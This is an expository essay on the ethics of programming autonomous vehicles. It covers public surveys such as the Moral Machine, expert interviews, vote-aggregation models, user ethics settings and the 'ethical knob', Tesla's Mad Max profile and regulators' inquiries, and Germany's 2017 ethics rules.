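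In the third survey, participants who imagined riding with a family member still rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for their own.

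Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) gives an example in which four owners each decide whether their vehicle would hit a wall or five pedestrians. Each owner gets 16 points if all four choose the wall and 8 if all choose the pedestrians. An owner who chooses the wall alone gets 4 while the others get 12, so she would do better to choose the pedestrians too. The points make sense if the owners are sometimes pedestrians themselves.

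A law could remove the temptation by requiring every vehicle to minimise casualties, but participants disliked that too. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, though it was higher for software than for human drivers. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a vehicle was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. The researchers concluded that regulation might cause more deaths overall by delaying the adoption of safer vehicles. They also warned that the gap reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last.

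The gap would probably be smaller among real buyers. Participants had just imagined their own car killing them in a crash, whereas a real buyer would face only a tiny chance of one. Even the protective car scored only 50, so many people were reluctant to buy any automated vehicle. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the vehicle, and most presumably don't know whether it would protect them in such a crash.

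### The Moral Machine

In 2016 Rahwan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put similar dilemmas on a website called the Moral Machine, and Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). According to *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025), the site collected over 40 million decisions from around the world. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate human answers, includes a typical question in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill a woman, a boy and a girl on a crossing, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, who are a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman.

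Someone who swerves here might want to save the children, or might think that passengers should bear the risk. A single answer can't show which, so the site varied the details from question to question. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists nine factors: age, sex, social status, fitness, species (human or pet), whether pedestrians are crossing legally, the number of characters, whether the car swerves, and whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians. For each factor, researchers calculate how much changing it alters the chance that participants spare a group, averaged over the other factors. For instance, if participants spared the young 75 percent of the time and the old 25 percent, the effect of age would be 50 percentage points.

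Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare people crossing legally and people of higher status, and weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. We can infer little about the social dilemma from that last result, because participants judged the crash as outsiders and did not have to imagine themselves in the car.

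Awad and colleagues sorted the countries into three clusters. The Western one includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists largely of Latin American countries. The preference for the young was strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. People in the Southern cluster also showed less preference for humans over pets than people in the other clusters did. The weak preference for pedestrians was about the same in all three.

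The table shows four countries' scores, which *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes from the project's website. Scores range from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest.

| Preference | USA | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
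| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Japan's score of 0 means that Japanese participants gave the number of deaths less weight than participants in any other ranked country did, not that they were indifferent to it. People in two countries with very different scores may still agree about simple cases. They would disagree mainly when the factors conflict, for example when a vehicle could save either two children or three pensioners.

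### When equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine always made people choose between two groups, so someone who thought a vehicle should ignore age could not say so. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people a third option, that the vehicle should treat both groups equally. Most participants chose it for characteristics such as age, sex and status.

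The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Suppose half the participants always save the young and the other half ignore age, so they save the young half the time. Overall, the young are saved 75 percent of the time. That is the same 50-point effect as in the earlier example, although half the participants reject age as a criterion. The figure would also be the same if every participant mildly preferred the young, and the Moral Machine's averages don't distinguish between these possibilities.

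Equal treatment is easy to endorse partly because many different policies satisfy it. A vehicle could toss a coin, stay in its lane or save the larger group without considering who is in it. Someone might also save a child in a particular emergency and still oppose a rule that ranks people by age. Bigman and Gray's question is closer to the one designers face, because designers have to write rules.

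### Risk instead of certain death

In the surveys described so far, someone died whichever option was chosen. De Melo and colleagues replaced certain death with a stated chance of serious injury. Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, programmed a vehicle that would encounter five pedestrians on the road in a tunnel. It could drive into the wall and endanger the participant riding in it, or continue and endanger the pedestrians.

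In the first of four experiments, 94 people faced the same percentage risk as each pedestrian, from 10 to 90 percent. They chose the wall less often as the risk rose. Someone who only wanted to minimise injuries would always have chosen it, and had more reason to do so at high risk, because the wall prevents 0.4 expected injuries at 10 percent (0.5 minus 0.1) and 3.6 at 90 percent (4.5 minus 0.9). The second experiment varied the two risks separately. Its 276 participants chose the wall more often when their own risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high.

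In the third experiment, 111 people were asked how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before their vehicle chose the wall. On average, this threshold rose with the participant's own risk but stayed below it, which de Melo and colleagues present as evidence that people often make the utilitarian choice. The result is also compatible with people strongly favoring themselves. With five pedestrians, a participant who faced a 50 percent risk and counted everyone equally would choose the wall once each pedestrian's risk passed 10 percent. If she waited until it passed 40 percent, her threshold would still be below her own risk, but she would be counting one injury to herself as equal to four injuries to pedestrians.

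In the last experiment, 200 people faced a 90 percent risk themselves. Before choosing, some read that most participants in earlier studies had chosen the wall when the pedestrians' risk was also high, and others read that few had. A computer script then played three other owners, whose choices matched what the participant had read. People were more likely to choose the wall if they thought others did. Many chose it even when they thought others didn't, contrary to the prediction that owners will all end up protecting themselves. But the danger was simulated, so the experiment can't show how many people would accept a real one.

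Other people's choices influence what people want, which complicates the use of any survey. Publishing the result that most people want a protective car could persuade more people to want one.

Krügel and Uhl studied a choice closer to those a planner makes every few moments. They asked a representative sample in Germany to use an interactive graphic to position a vehicle between road users on either side, so that moving it away from one side brought it nearer the other. Participants' choices differed from those of a vehicle that only tries to avoid collisions, and they accepted some risk themselves to benefit others. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be milder for everyday risks than for certain death. This is plausible, because giving a cyclist more room is a much smaller sacrifice for a passenger than dying for her.

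### What experts say

For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts about two cases. Most of the experts had direct experience of developing automated vehicles, and three were from regulatory bodies. In one case, a vehicle rounds a blind bend and has to hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls into the vehicle's path, and it can either hit the boulder and kill its occupant or mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the facts, for example by adding people or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

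Eight experts changed their minds about both cases and thirteen about neither. Eleven wavered but did not adopt a new position. Seventeen cited the number of lives, ten cited traffic rules and ten cited who was responsible for the danger. Five would consider how good the people were or how valuable they were to society, and one gave the example of choosing between Nelson Mandela and Charles Manson. Three insisted on protecting the occupant whatever the facts.

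Some reasons for saving the larger group were practical. Two experts pointed out that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so steering away from the group is safer. Others argued, as Kauppinen does, that the occupant, unlike the pedestrian, had accepted the risks of travelling. One applied this even to children in the vehicle because their parents had chosen to put them there, although the children had not chosen to take the risk.

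The counts don't show which considerations matter most to experts, because the interviewers adapted their follow-up questions to each person's answers and one person could hold several of the views. Milford and colleagues describe a 2023 survey by Sui in which 460 members of the public tended to protect themselves when they were in the car but save the larger group when only pedestrians were in danger. Respondents preferred a "hybrid" vehicle that treated the two situations differently. Experts who want to save the most lives might also want their own cars to protect them when they are inside.

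Suryana, Calvert and colleagues at Delft studied an ordinary driving decision in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025). They interviewed 18 experts from universities and industry and showed them a video in which a vehicle on a two-way road comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, but the oncoming lane is empty and the passenger has to get to an important meeting.

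Several experts said that the vehicle should cross the line and overtake, because staying behind might disrupt traffic, stress the cyclist and frustrate the passenger. Only the specialist in law said that it should stay behind. The questions in this part of the interview were about what the vehicle would do, so the experts volunteered their opinions about what it should do. The description may have influenced them, since it gave the passenger a deadline and the cyclist nothing comparable.

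Later in the interview, the experts ranked the three parties from the Delft simulation (passenger, cyclist and policymaker) by how much their intentions should count. They also ranked three manoeuvres, each of which disregards one of the parties:

- Staying behind disregards the passenger.
- Overtaking within the lane disregards the cyclist.
- Overtaking through the oncoming lane disregards the policymaker.

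This is the most direct question in these studies about whose interests should come first in an ordinary manoeuvre, but the researchers left the rankings for a later paper.

The researchers drew an order of priority from the experts' reasons. The 2025 version puts safety first but doesn't specify whose. In the journal version, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026) put the safety of vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians, above everything else. Regulation and the safety of the wider traffic system are important but conditional, and comfort and efficiency count only when safety isn't compromised. Both versions draw on the same interviews, so the change came from the researchers' interpretation. The new order is more useful to an engineer, but it depends more on the researchers' judgement.

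### From opinions to software

Some researchers already judge machines by people's opinions. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) gave the cyclist case to vision-language models, which interpret images and answer in words, and compared the models' decisions with what experts recommended. Adding explicit human reasons to the instructions moved the decisions closer to the experts' recommendation. The research on scaling laws measures how far language models' choices are from the average answers on the Moral Machine. A model that closely matches those answers chooses much as the website's visitors did, which doesn't show that it chooses well.

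*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2018) proposes resolving a vehicle's ethical dilemmas by simulating a vote. People first choose between pairs of outcomes. The software learns a model of each person's preferences from those choices and combines the models into one. In a new dilemma, the vehicle uses the combined model to pick the outcome that the voters would probably have favoured. The researchers tried this with Moral Machine answers from about 1.3 million people, but only as a proof of concept.

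*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes a similar learning step, but with countries as the voters. A list of 24 numbers, f, describes each outcome, and each country has a list of 24 weights, u, showing how much each feature matters to it. The researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a country prefers outcome a to outcome b is:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u · (f_a − f_b)))

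The dot means that the software multiplies each difference between the outcomes by its weight and adds up the results. It adjusts the weights to best fit the country's recorded choices. In a new dilemma, each country's vote goes to the outcome with the higher weighted total. The researchers left out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and countries whose model predicted less than half of the choices it had learned from. That left 137 countries. The second requirement is very low, since tossing a coin would predict about half.

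The way the software combines voters' preferences can also change what the vehicle does. Suppose a manoeuvre would make a cyclist safer by one unit and the vehicle's passenger less safe by two. Two voters give both people's safety a weight of 1, and a third gives the cyclist's safety 10 and the passenger's 1. If the voters decide by majority, they reject the manoeuvre two to one. If the software averages their weights, the cyclist's safety gets 4 and the passenger's gets 1, so the vehicle makes the manoeuvre. In the Bradley-Terry model, people who answer more consistently get larger weights, so averaging gives them more influence.

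Majority voting can fail in a different way when there are three options. Suppose one expert ranks the passenger first, then the cyclist, then the policymaker. A second ranks the cyclist first, then the policymaker, then the passenger. A third ranks the policymaker first, then the passenger, then the cyclist. Two of the three put the passenger above the cyclist, two put the cyclist above the policymaker, and two put the policymaker above the passenger, so the majority has no consistent ranking. Averaging the experts' weights always produces one, but someone has to decide that averaging is fair.

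Somebody also has to decide who the voters are. If each country gets one vote, a small country has as much say as India. If each participant gets one, the result depends on where the website was popular.

### What a vote can't settle

A majority can be prejudiced. Moral Machine participants tended to spare people of higher status, so a vehicle that followed their preferences might hit a homeless person to avoid an executive. Collecting more votes reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that most voters share. Consulting experts isn't a complete remedy either, because five of the experts in the Swiss-led study would consider people's value to society. Designers could keep status out of the model, as the Munich researchers did with age and sex. That would be sensible, but designers would have to judge some preferences unacceptable for reasons that don't come from the vote.

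The samples are skewed as well. The Moral Machine's visitors were volunteers, mostly university-educated men in their twenties or thirties. Statisticians can correct for age and sex by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but correcting for people's positions in traffic is harder. De Melo and colleagues always put their participants in the vehicle, and they acknowledge that people might answer differently as pedestrians. Even a representative vote could be unfair to a minority. If 90 of every 100 residents drive and 10 cycle, the drivers can outvote the cyclists on how closely a vehicle may pass, even though the cyclists bear most of the risk.

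The crashes are also imaginary. Rahwan and colleagues concede that people today may not be able to predict how they would react to an unfamiliar technology, since they often misjudge how they will feel even about familiar situations. More recent studies use virtual reality to make the crashes more vivid, but participants still know that nobody will be hurt.

Even an excellent survey would show only what people approve of, and as Keeling pointed out, a society could agree on an immoral rule. The 2015 surveys raise a further problem, because the same person could approve of one car as a citizen and prefer another as a customer. Counting votes can't determine which of her answers a designer should use. Her answer as a citizen should count for more, because it takes account of the people outside the car. As a customer she was asked only what she would like to own, though pedestrians would bear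 part of the risk.

Defenders of the surveys can accept all this and still think preferences matter, because vehicles that people refuse to use won't save anyone, however ethically they are programmed. Rahwan and colleagues also argue that early research lets a society debate a technology before it becomes entrenched, and they credit the Moral Machine with contributing to the public debate that informs policy. They admit that this influence is hard to measure, because companies, and sometimes policymakers, don't reveal how they use behavioural research.

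Consultation also affects legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept a decision as properly made even if they disagree with it. A regulator who decides how much risk other road users must bear without consulting them gives them little reason to accept the result. Consultation doesn't make every outcome acceptable, since no majority could entitle a vehicle to treat homeless people as worth less. But many questions, such as how many minutes of delay a small reduction in risk is worth, have a range of defensible answers. A city deciding whether vehicles should leave 1.5 or 2 metres when passing cyclists would have good reason to ask its residents, especially those who cycle.

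## Should the user choose how considerate the vehicle is?

A city that fixes a passing distance decides for everyone who rides through it. It could instead let each user choose an ethics setting, which determines how far a vehicle favours its user over others. Philosophers and legal scholars have mostly discussed settings for fatal crashes. The settings that drivers can already buy concern speed and lane changes, which sound less serious but affect every trip.

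### Whose decision is it?

Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, draws his argument for user choice from medicine. In one of his examples, Jane has an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks a failing heart back into rhythm. While it is on, it tries to revive her whenever her heart fails. If a doctor switches it off because she wants no more resuscitation, it lets her die. Millar calls the device a moral proxy, something that answers a moral question on a person's behalf, because it carries out a decision about her care whether it is on or off. Doctors once made such decisions for their patients and often lied to them. The profession now regards that as paternalism and expects doctors to get informed consent. The patient must understand the options, choose freely among a reasonably full set of them and be able to change her mind.

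Millar gives the example of Steve, whose automated vehicle is approaching a narrow tunnel when a child runs out and trips in front of the entrance. The vehicle can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. If the manufacturer has programmed it to protect Steve, it is acting as the manufacturer's proxy, though Steve may feel obliged to risk his own life for a child. Millar considers this paternalistic even if the programming matches what Steve wants, because nobody asked him. Millar thinks designers should explain the options to Steve and let him choose, since his life is at risk and the manufacturer's isn't.

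The comparison with medicine only partly fits this case. Jane's choice is about her own treatment, but Steve's setting also decides whether the child lives, and nobody has asked the child either. Millar prefers Steve to the manufacturer because Steve's life is at risk, and that reason applies equally to the child. The argument therefore shows that the manufacturer has no special authority to decide, but not that Steve does. It is strongest if Steve wants to give up his own protection, because that choice does not endanger the child.

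### How the knob would work

Three legal scholars at the University of Bologna, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, worked out what a user's choice might look like. Their imaginary control has three positions:

- Altruist: the vehicle always sacrifices its passengers to save other people.
- Impartial: it minimises deaths, and uses a default or a random choice when the numbers are equal.
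- Egoist: it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers.

A user could change the knob's setting between trips, for example when she has a child on board. The egoist setting could even favor members of her family outside the vehicle.

Three positions are enough only if the software knows who will die. For uncertain cases, Contissa and colleagues propose a knob that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Its position, x, is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight of another person's. If swerving endangers only the passenger and staying on course endangers only the other person, the vehicle compares two figures and takes the option with the lower one:

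score for swerving = x × passenger's chance of dying

score for staying on course = (1 − x) × other person's chance of dying

At 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as the other person's. Suppose swerving gives the passenger a 50 percent chance of dying, and staying on course gives a pedestrian a 90 percent chance. Swerving scores 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.36, so the vehicle swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were only 70 percent, the score for staying on course would fall to 0.28 and the vehicle would hit him, though an impartial vehicle would still swerve.

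A mild setting therefore changes the outcome only in fairly close cases. At 0.6, it does so only when the passenger's danger is less than the pedestrian's but more than two thirds of it. At 0.95, a danger above about a twentieth of the pedestrian's is enough, so the vehicle would take a course certain to kill a pedestrian rather than expose its passenger to a 10 percent risk. In Contissa and colleagues' most extreme example, a user values his own life 99 times as much as a stranger's, and the vehicle kills someone for certain to spare the user a 2 percent risk. They doubt that the law would accept such settings and think each legal system would have to set a limit.

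It is also hard to see how a user could give informed consent to a number like 0.6. Few people buying a car could work out that, in the earlier example of the cyclist and the lorry, any setting above 0.8 would make the vehicle brake gently for its passenger's sake.

### Who would be liable?

The knob would change who is legally responsible for a death. Contissa and colleagues compare how the law would treat a human driver, a programmer and a user with a knob in three situations. Their answers depend largely on the defence of necessity described earlier, which usually applies only if the danger is present, serious and not voluntarily caused by the person, and the act is proportionate to the danger.

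| The choice | Human driver who stays on course | Programmer who made the vehicle stay on course | User with a knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit several pedestrians, or swerve and kill one passer-by | The law can accept this, because it condemns killing more than letting die | Doubtful | The setting is irrelevant, and the vehicle should minimise deaths |
| Hit one pedestrian, or swerve and kill the occupant | Necessity covers it | Depends on the country | Necessity may excuse an egoist setting |
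| Hit several pedestrians, or swerve and kill the occupant | Necessity covers it | No justification anywhere | Necessity may excuse an egoist setting |

The programmer is in the weakest legal position because he is in no danger himself. The knob returns the decision to the user, whose own life is at stake, so a court might spare the user criminal punishment, although he could still owe compensation. Insurers would presumably charge more for egoist settings. The manufacturer would have little liability unless it had offered an illegal setting, in which case Contissa and colleagues, following Patrick Lin, would hold it liable along with the user.

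They may be too confident about the necessity defence. They argue that a user who sets the knob in advance can't claim merely to have let the vehicle continue on its course, because he chose what it would do. But setting it in advance also weakens his necessity defence, since nobody is in danger at that point. A court might still accept the defence because the setting takes effect only once the danger is present. If the court rejected it, the user would have taken over the manufacturer's liability without gaining the driver's excuse.

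### The case for one setting for everybody

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that free choice would make everyone less safe, including the people who choose. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises their example of three people in two cars. One person is expected to die if the cars minimise harm, compared with 1.5 if each car protects its own occupants. These numbers fit a crash in which one car carries two people, the other carries one, and only one car's occupants can survive. Cars that minimise harm save the pair. If each car protects its own occupants, and either car's occupants are equally likely to die, the expected number of deaths is the average of one and two. Each person's chance of dying rises from a third to a half.

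This shows that universal selfishness is worse, but not why anyone would choose it. Gogoll and Müller explain the choice by imagining a driver, Johanna, who plays a game against everyone else on the road. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose every dilemma forces a vehicle to either sacrifice its only occupant or kill two people outside. Each year, everyone has a 1 in a million chance of being that occupant and a 2 in a million chance of being one of the two outside. The table gives Johanna's chance of dying, per million.

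| Johanna's vehicle | Everyone else's vehicle minimises deaths | Everyone else's vehicle protects its occupant |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | 1 | 3 |
| Protects Johanna | 0 | 2 |

Johanna lowers her risk by 1 if she chooses protection, whatever the others do. Everyone else can reason the same way, so they all end up with a risk of 2 when they could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be considerate doesn't solve it, because each person still gains by breaking the promise. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović quotes Gogoll and Müller's solution, which is for the government to bind manufacturers to one rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

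The game treats people as if they spent equal time inside and outside vehicles. A woman who rides everywhere might have a 3 in a million chance of being the occupant in such a case and a 1 in a million chance of being outside. The mandatory rule would raise her risk from 1 to 3 in a million and lower the risk of a man who never rides from 2 in a million to zero. The rule would still save lives overall, but Gogoll and Müller's claim that it serves everybody's interest holds only where people split their time fairly equally between the two roles.

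The benefit also depends on the occupant being outnumbered. When one occupant faces one pedestrian, one person dies under either setting, so minimising deaths gains nothing. Millar's tunnel is such a case, so we can't use the game to choose between Steve and the child.

Johanna also has to be fairly selfish for the game to work. Switching from protection to minimising deaths raises her own risk of death by 1 in a million and lowers other people's by a total of 2 in a million. She would switch voluntarily if she counted a stranger's life as worth more than half her own. The evidence on whether people value strangers that highly is mixed. The Germans whom Krügel and Uhl surveyed accepted some risk for others' benefit, but Bracanović cites a poll in which 64 percent said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. Gogoll and Müller expect considerate users to give up once they notice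 that selfish ones are taking advantage of them. The users being taken advantage of are those with a risk of 3 in the table.

Finally, the game assumes that everyone is already using an automated vehicle. Contissa and colleagues worry that a compulsory impartial setting would put people off, as surveys of buyers suggest, and leave humans doing more of the driving. That is a reason to choose the compulsory rule carefully. The game supports having a common rule more strongly than it supports minimising deaths. A government could instead make the duty-of-care rules compulsory, and Johanna would still be unable to opt out.

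### Could vehicles have no ethics setting at all?

Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting. He thinks a selfish user treats other people merely as means, which Kant's ethics forbids. A customer can presume that a pizza courier agrees to bring the pizza, but not that he agrees to die so that the customer's vehicle can avoid a truck. With a mandatory setting, the state would treat people the same way, and would also take away their moral judgement in situations where lives depend on it. He thinks leaving the decision to humans wouldn't help, because an expert committee that could freeze time before each crash and choose the victims without consulting them would wrong them just as much.

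He also expects utilitarians to worry about side effects. The philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery", in which a computer picks a healthy person at random for doctors to kill, so that his organs can save two or more patients. The lottery would save lives in theory, but it would also terrify people. Bracanović sees a similar problem with vehicles that might sacrifice their passengers, and concludes that vehicles should have no rules for choosing one life over another.

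The objection about means is weaker than it looks. In one of Bracanović's own examples, a plane-crash survivor kills and eats another because he needs the victim's body to survive. A vehicle that hits a pedestrian to avoid a wall would usually do better if she weren't there at all. Hitting her wrongs her by putting her in danger, but it doesn't use her as a means. The comparison with the lottery is also imperfect, since Harris's victim was safe until the computer chose him, whereas everyone in the table faces a higher risk without the rule. People may still be frightened of a vehicle even if the rule lowers their risk, and if they are, they won't get in.

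Designers also can't leave out the setting except for rare crashes. A planner with no rule for choosing victims still has weights for the passenger's time and the space it leaves a cyclist, and somebody has to choose those weights.

### Pigou's two roads

Drivers can end up in a similar game when nobody's life is at risk. The economist Arthur Pigou described one in 1920, with a wide road and a narrow road between the same two places. In one version, the wide road always takes 60 minutes, and the narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so it takes 30 minutes when half the drivers use it.

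Navigation software that serves each user alone will always pick the narrow road, because it never takes longer than 60 minutes and usually takes less. If every driver has such software, they all take the narrow road and all need 60 minutes. With a share s of the drivers on the narrow road, the average time is:

average = s × 60s + (1 − s) × 60

The average travel time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when s is one half, with half the drivers taking 30 minutes and half taking 60. Nobody is slower than before, but every driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching. The even split therefore won't last if each app chooses only its own user's fastest route.

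A route app may have good reason to send some users the slower way, even if it is designed to serve only its own users. Suppose a fifth of all drivers use it, and everyone else is on the narrow road. If it sends half of its users by the wide road, the narrow one takes 54 minutes and its users average 57, three minutes less than before. As long as they take turns, each of them gains. The drawback is that everyone who uses a rival app now takes 54 minutes, and so gains twice as much as the considerate app's own users. An app that served all drivers could cut its users' average to 45 minutes.

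A user who has consented to take turns on the slower road, and who can see both travel times, has no grounds for complaint when her turn comes. An app that told her the wide road was quicker would be deceiving her, even if the city as a whole gained. She would also need a way to skip her turn when she was rushing to hospital, though other users might abuse it.

A toll could achieve the split without any app acting against its user. If the toll on the narrow road equaled the value of 30 minutes of a driver's time, both routes would be equally attractive at an even split, and each app could keep finding its user the best deal. The toll would be unfair in its own way, because people value their time differently and some have much more money. The higher insurance premium for an egoist knob would work similarly, by charging the user for the risk he imposes on others. But money can't make up for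 a pedestrian's death the way it can for a lost half hour.

### Tesla's speed profiles

Users can already influence other people's risk without an ethical knob. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, lets them choose a speed profile. In October 2025 Tesla added a slower profile called Sloth, and about a week later it added a faster one called Mad Max, a name it had first used in 2018 for an aggressive mode in its older Autopilot system. According to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla brings back ‘Mad Max’ ‘Full Self-Driving’ mode that ignores speed limits*, Mad Max has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the profile called Hurry. Electrek reported that within a day people had seen cars in the new mode rolling through stop signs and driving more than 15 mph over the limit.

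Those sightings don't show how often such things happen, but the danger to other people is easy to see. Driving at 45 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit saves the user 40 seconds per mile, but it more than doubles the braking distance and makes a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars much less likely to survive.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information about the mode later that month. Shepardson of Reuters quotes the agency as saying the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic laws. Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters, but it reposted a social media message recommending Mad Max to anyone running late.

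NHTSA's statement places responsibility on the person who picks the setting, much as the ethical knob would. It leaves open what a manufacturer may offer. In 2022, according to Electrek, NHTSA forced Tesla to recall FSD Beta, an earlier version of the system, because it made rolling stops. The driver was supposed to be supervising then too, but NHTSA still treated the software's traffic offence as Tesla's to fix. This is close to the view that a manufacturer should answer for the illegal choices it makes available.

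The request about Mad Max was separate from NHTSA's wider investigations of the system, which have different subjects:

- Traffic violations. In October 2025, before Mad Max returned, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million vehicles. Shepardson counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of them, a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light and then crashed. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* describes the inquiry as a preliminary evaluation that could lead to a recall.
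- Poor visibility. NHTSA began this inquiry in October 2024 after four collisions. In March 2026 it moved the case up to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.
- School zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and includes three links to videos, and NHTSA's file lists no crashes or injuries. The agency opened the case on 9 October 2026 but has yet to decide whether to investigate. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* puts the deadline at about 21 January 2027.

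None of this is a finding that Mad Max is defective. But two of the recent cases show that holding the human responsible gives other road users little protection. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators haven't confirmed that the system was active, but a sleeping driver can't correct a car's speed, whoever is legally responsible for it. A driverless robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so if one speeds past a school, its operator can't blame a driver's choice of profile.

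### What can users safely decide?

Comfort is the easiest thing to leave to the user, because nobody outside the vehicle has reason to care how warm it is or, within limits, how gently it pulls away from a light. Emergency braking is the exception, since a passenger's preference for a smooth ride should not stop the vehicle from braking hard. In the 2018 Uber crash, the software could not brake hard for a pedestrian because Uber had wanted to avoid erratic driving.

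Users can also choose their route, including a slower, prettier one. A fast route may add to other people's delay, but a city can deal with that through tolls and road closures that apply to everyone. It can also close a street outside a school at certain hours, which is better than relying on every user to avoid it.

Letting users choose the vehicle's pace within the law needs more care. A user may prefer to drive below the limit or stay in one lane, but a single profile can control several things at once. "Hurry" might mean a higher speed on an empty road, a shorter distance to the car in front or less room for a cyclist. The first may be harmless, but the other two make other people less safe. Manufacturers should separate these settings, or at least ensure that every profile gives other road users the same minimum protection.

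The earlier ceiling of 5 per million on any one person's risk could serve as this minimum. Behind a cyclist, users could choose whether the vehicle waits or passes widely when the oncoming lane is clear, but no setting would permit a close pass. Obeying the speed limit isn't enough to ensure this, because a vehicle can pass too closely at a legal speed.

Users should not be free to adjust how much their own lives count against other people's. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, a chapter from 2022, proposes combining personal and mandatory settings, and supports this with research on how the presentation of options affects what people choose. One reasonable combination would let users give their own lives less weight, but not more. This would also meet the strongest part of Millar's argument. Steve could tell his vehicle to spare a child at his own expense, as long as this endangered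 no third person. If his daughter were in the back seat, the vehicle would have to return to the common rule.

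## What do laws and official guidelines require?

Binding rules in the European Union limit how a manufacturer can program a driverless vehicle to weigh lives in a crash. Some of these rules' main ideas appeared earlier in the work of a commission that Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules in June of that year. It had 14 members, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. They included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the country's largest motoring club and a bishop, but nobody from a pedestrians' or cyclists' organisation.

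### The German rules of 2017

Under the rules, the state should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. The vehicles should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. When some harm is unavoidable, protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property. The members knew that this priority could have bad results, for instance if damage to a road tanker caused an oil spill. They adopted it anyway, because software could apply it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

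Rule 9 covers choices between people:

- The software may not distinguish people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- It may not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

Despite the ban on offsetting victims, the Ethics Commission would accept programming that minimises their number if this reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". To explain how this differs from offsetting, it refers to a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The passengers on such a plane are particular people whom the state would kill to save others, whereas nobody knows who a vehicle's victims will be when engineers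 program it. The Ethics Commission compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everybody's risk before anyone knows who will be harmed.

Hardly any rule for minimising deaths would meet that condition. The one in the earlier game with Johanna would fail because it tripled the risk for a woman who rode everywhere, and real populations include people like her. The members could not agree on what a vehicle should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can only limit how many die, so they recommended further study.

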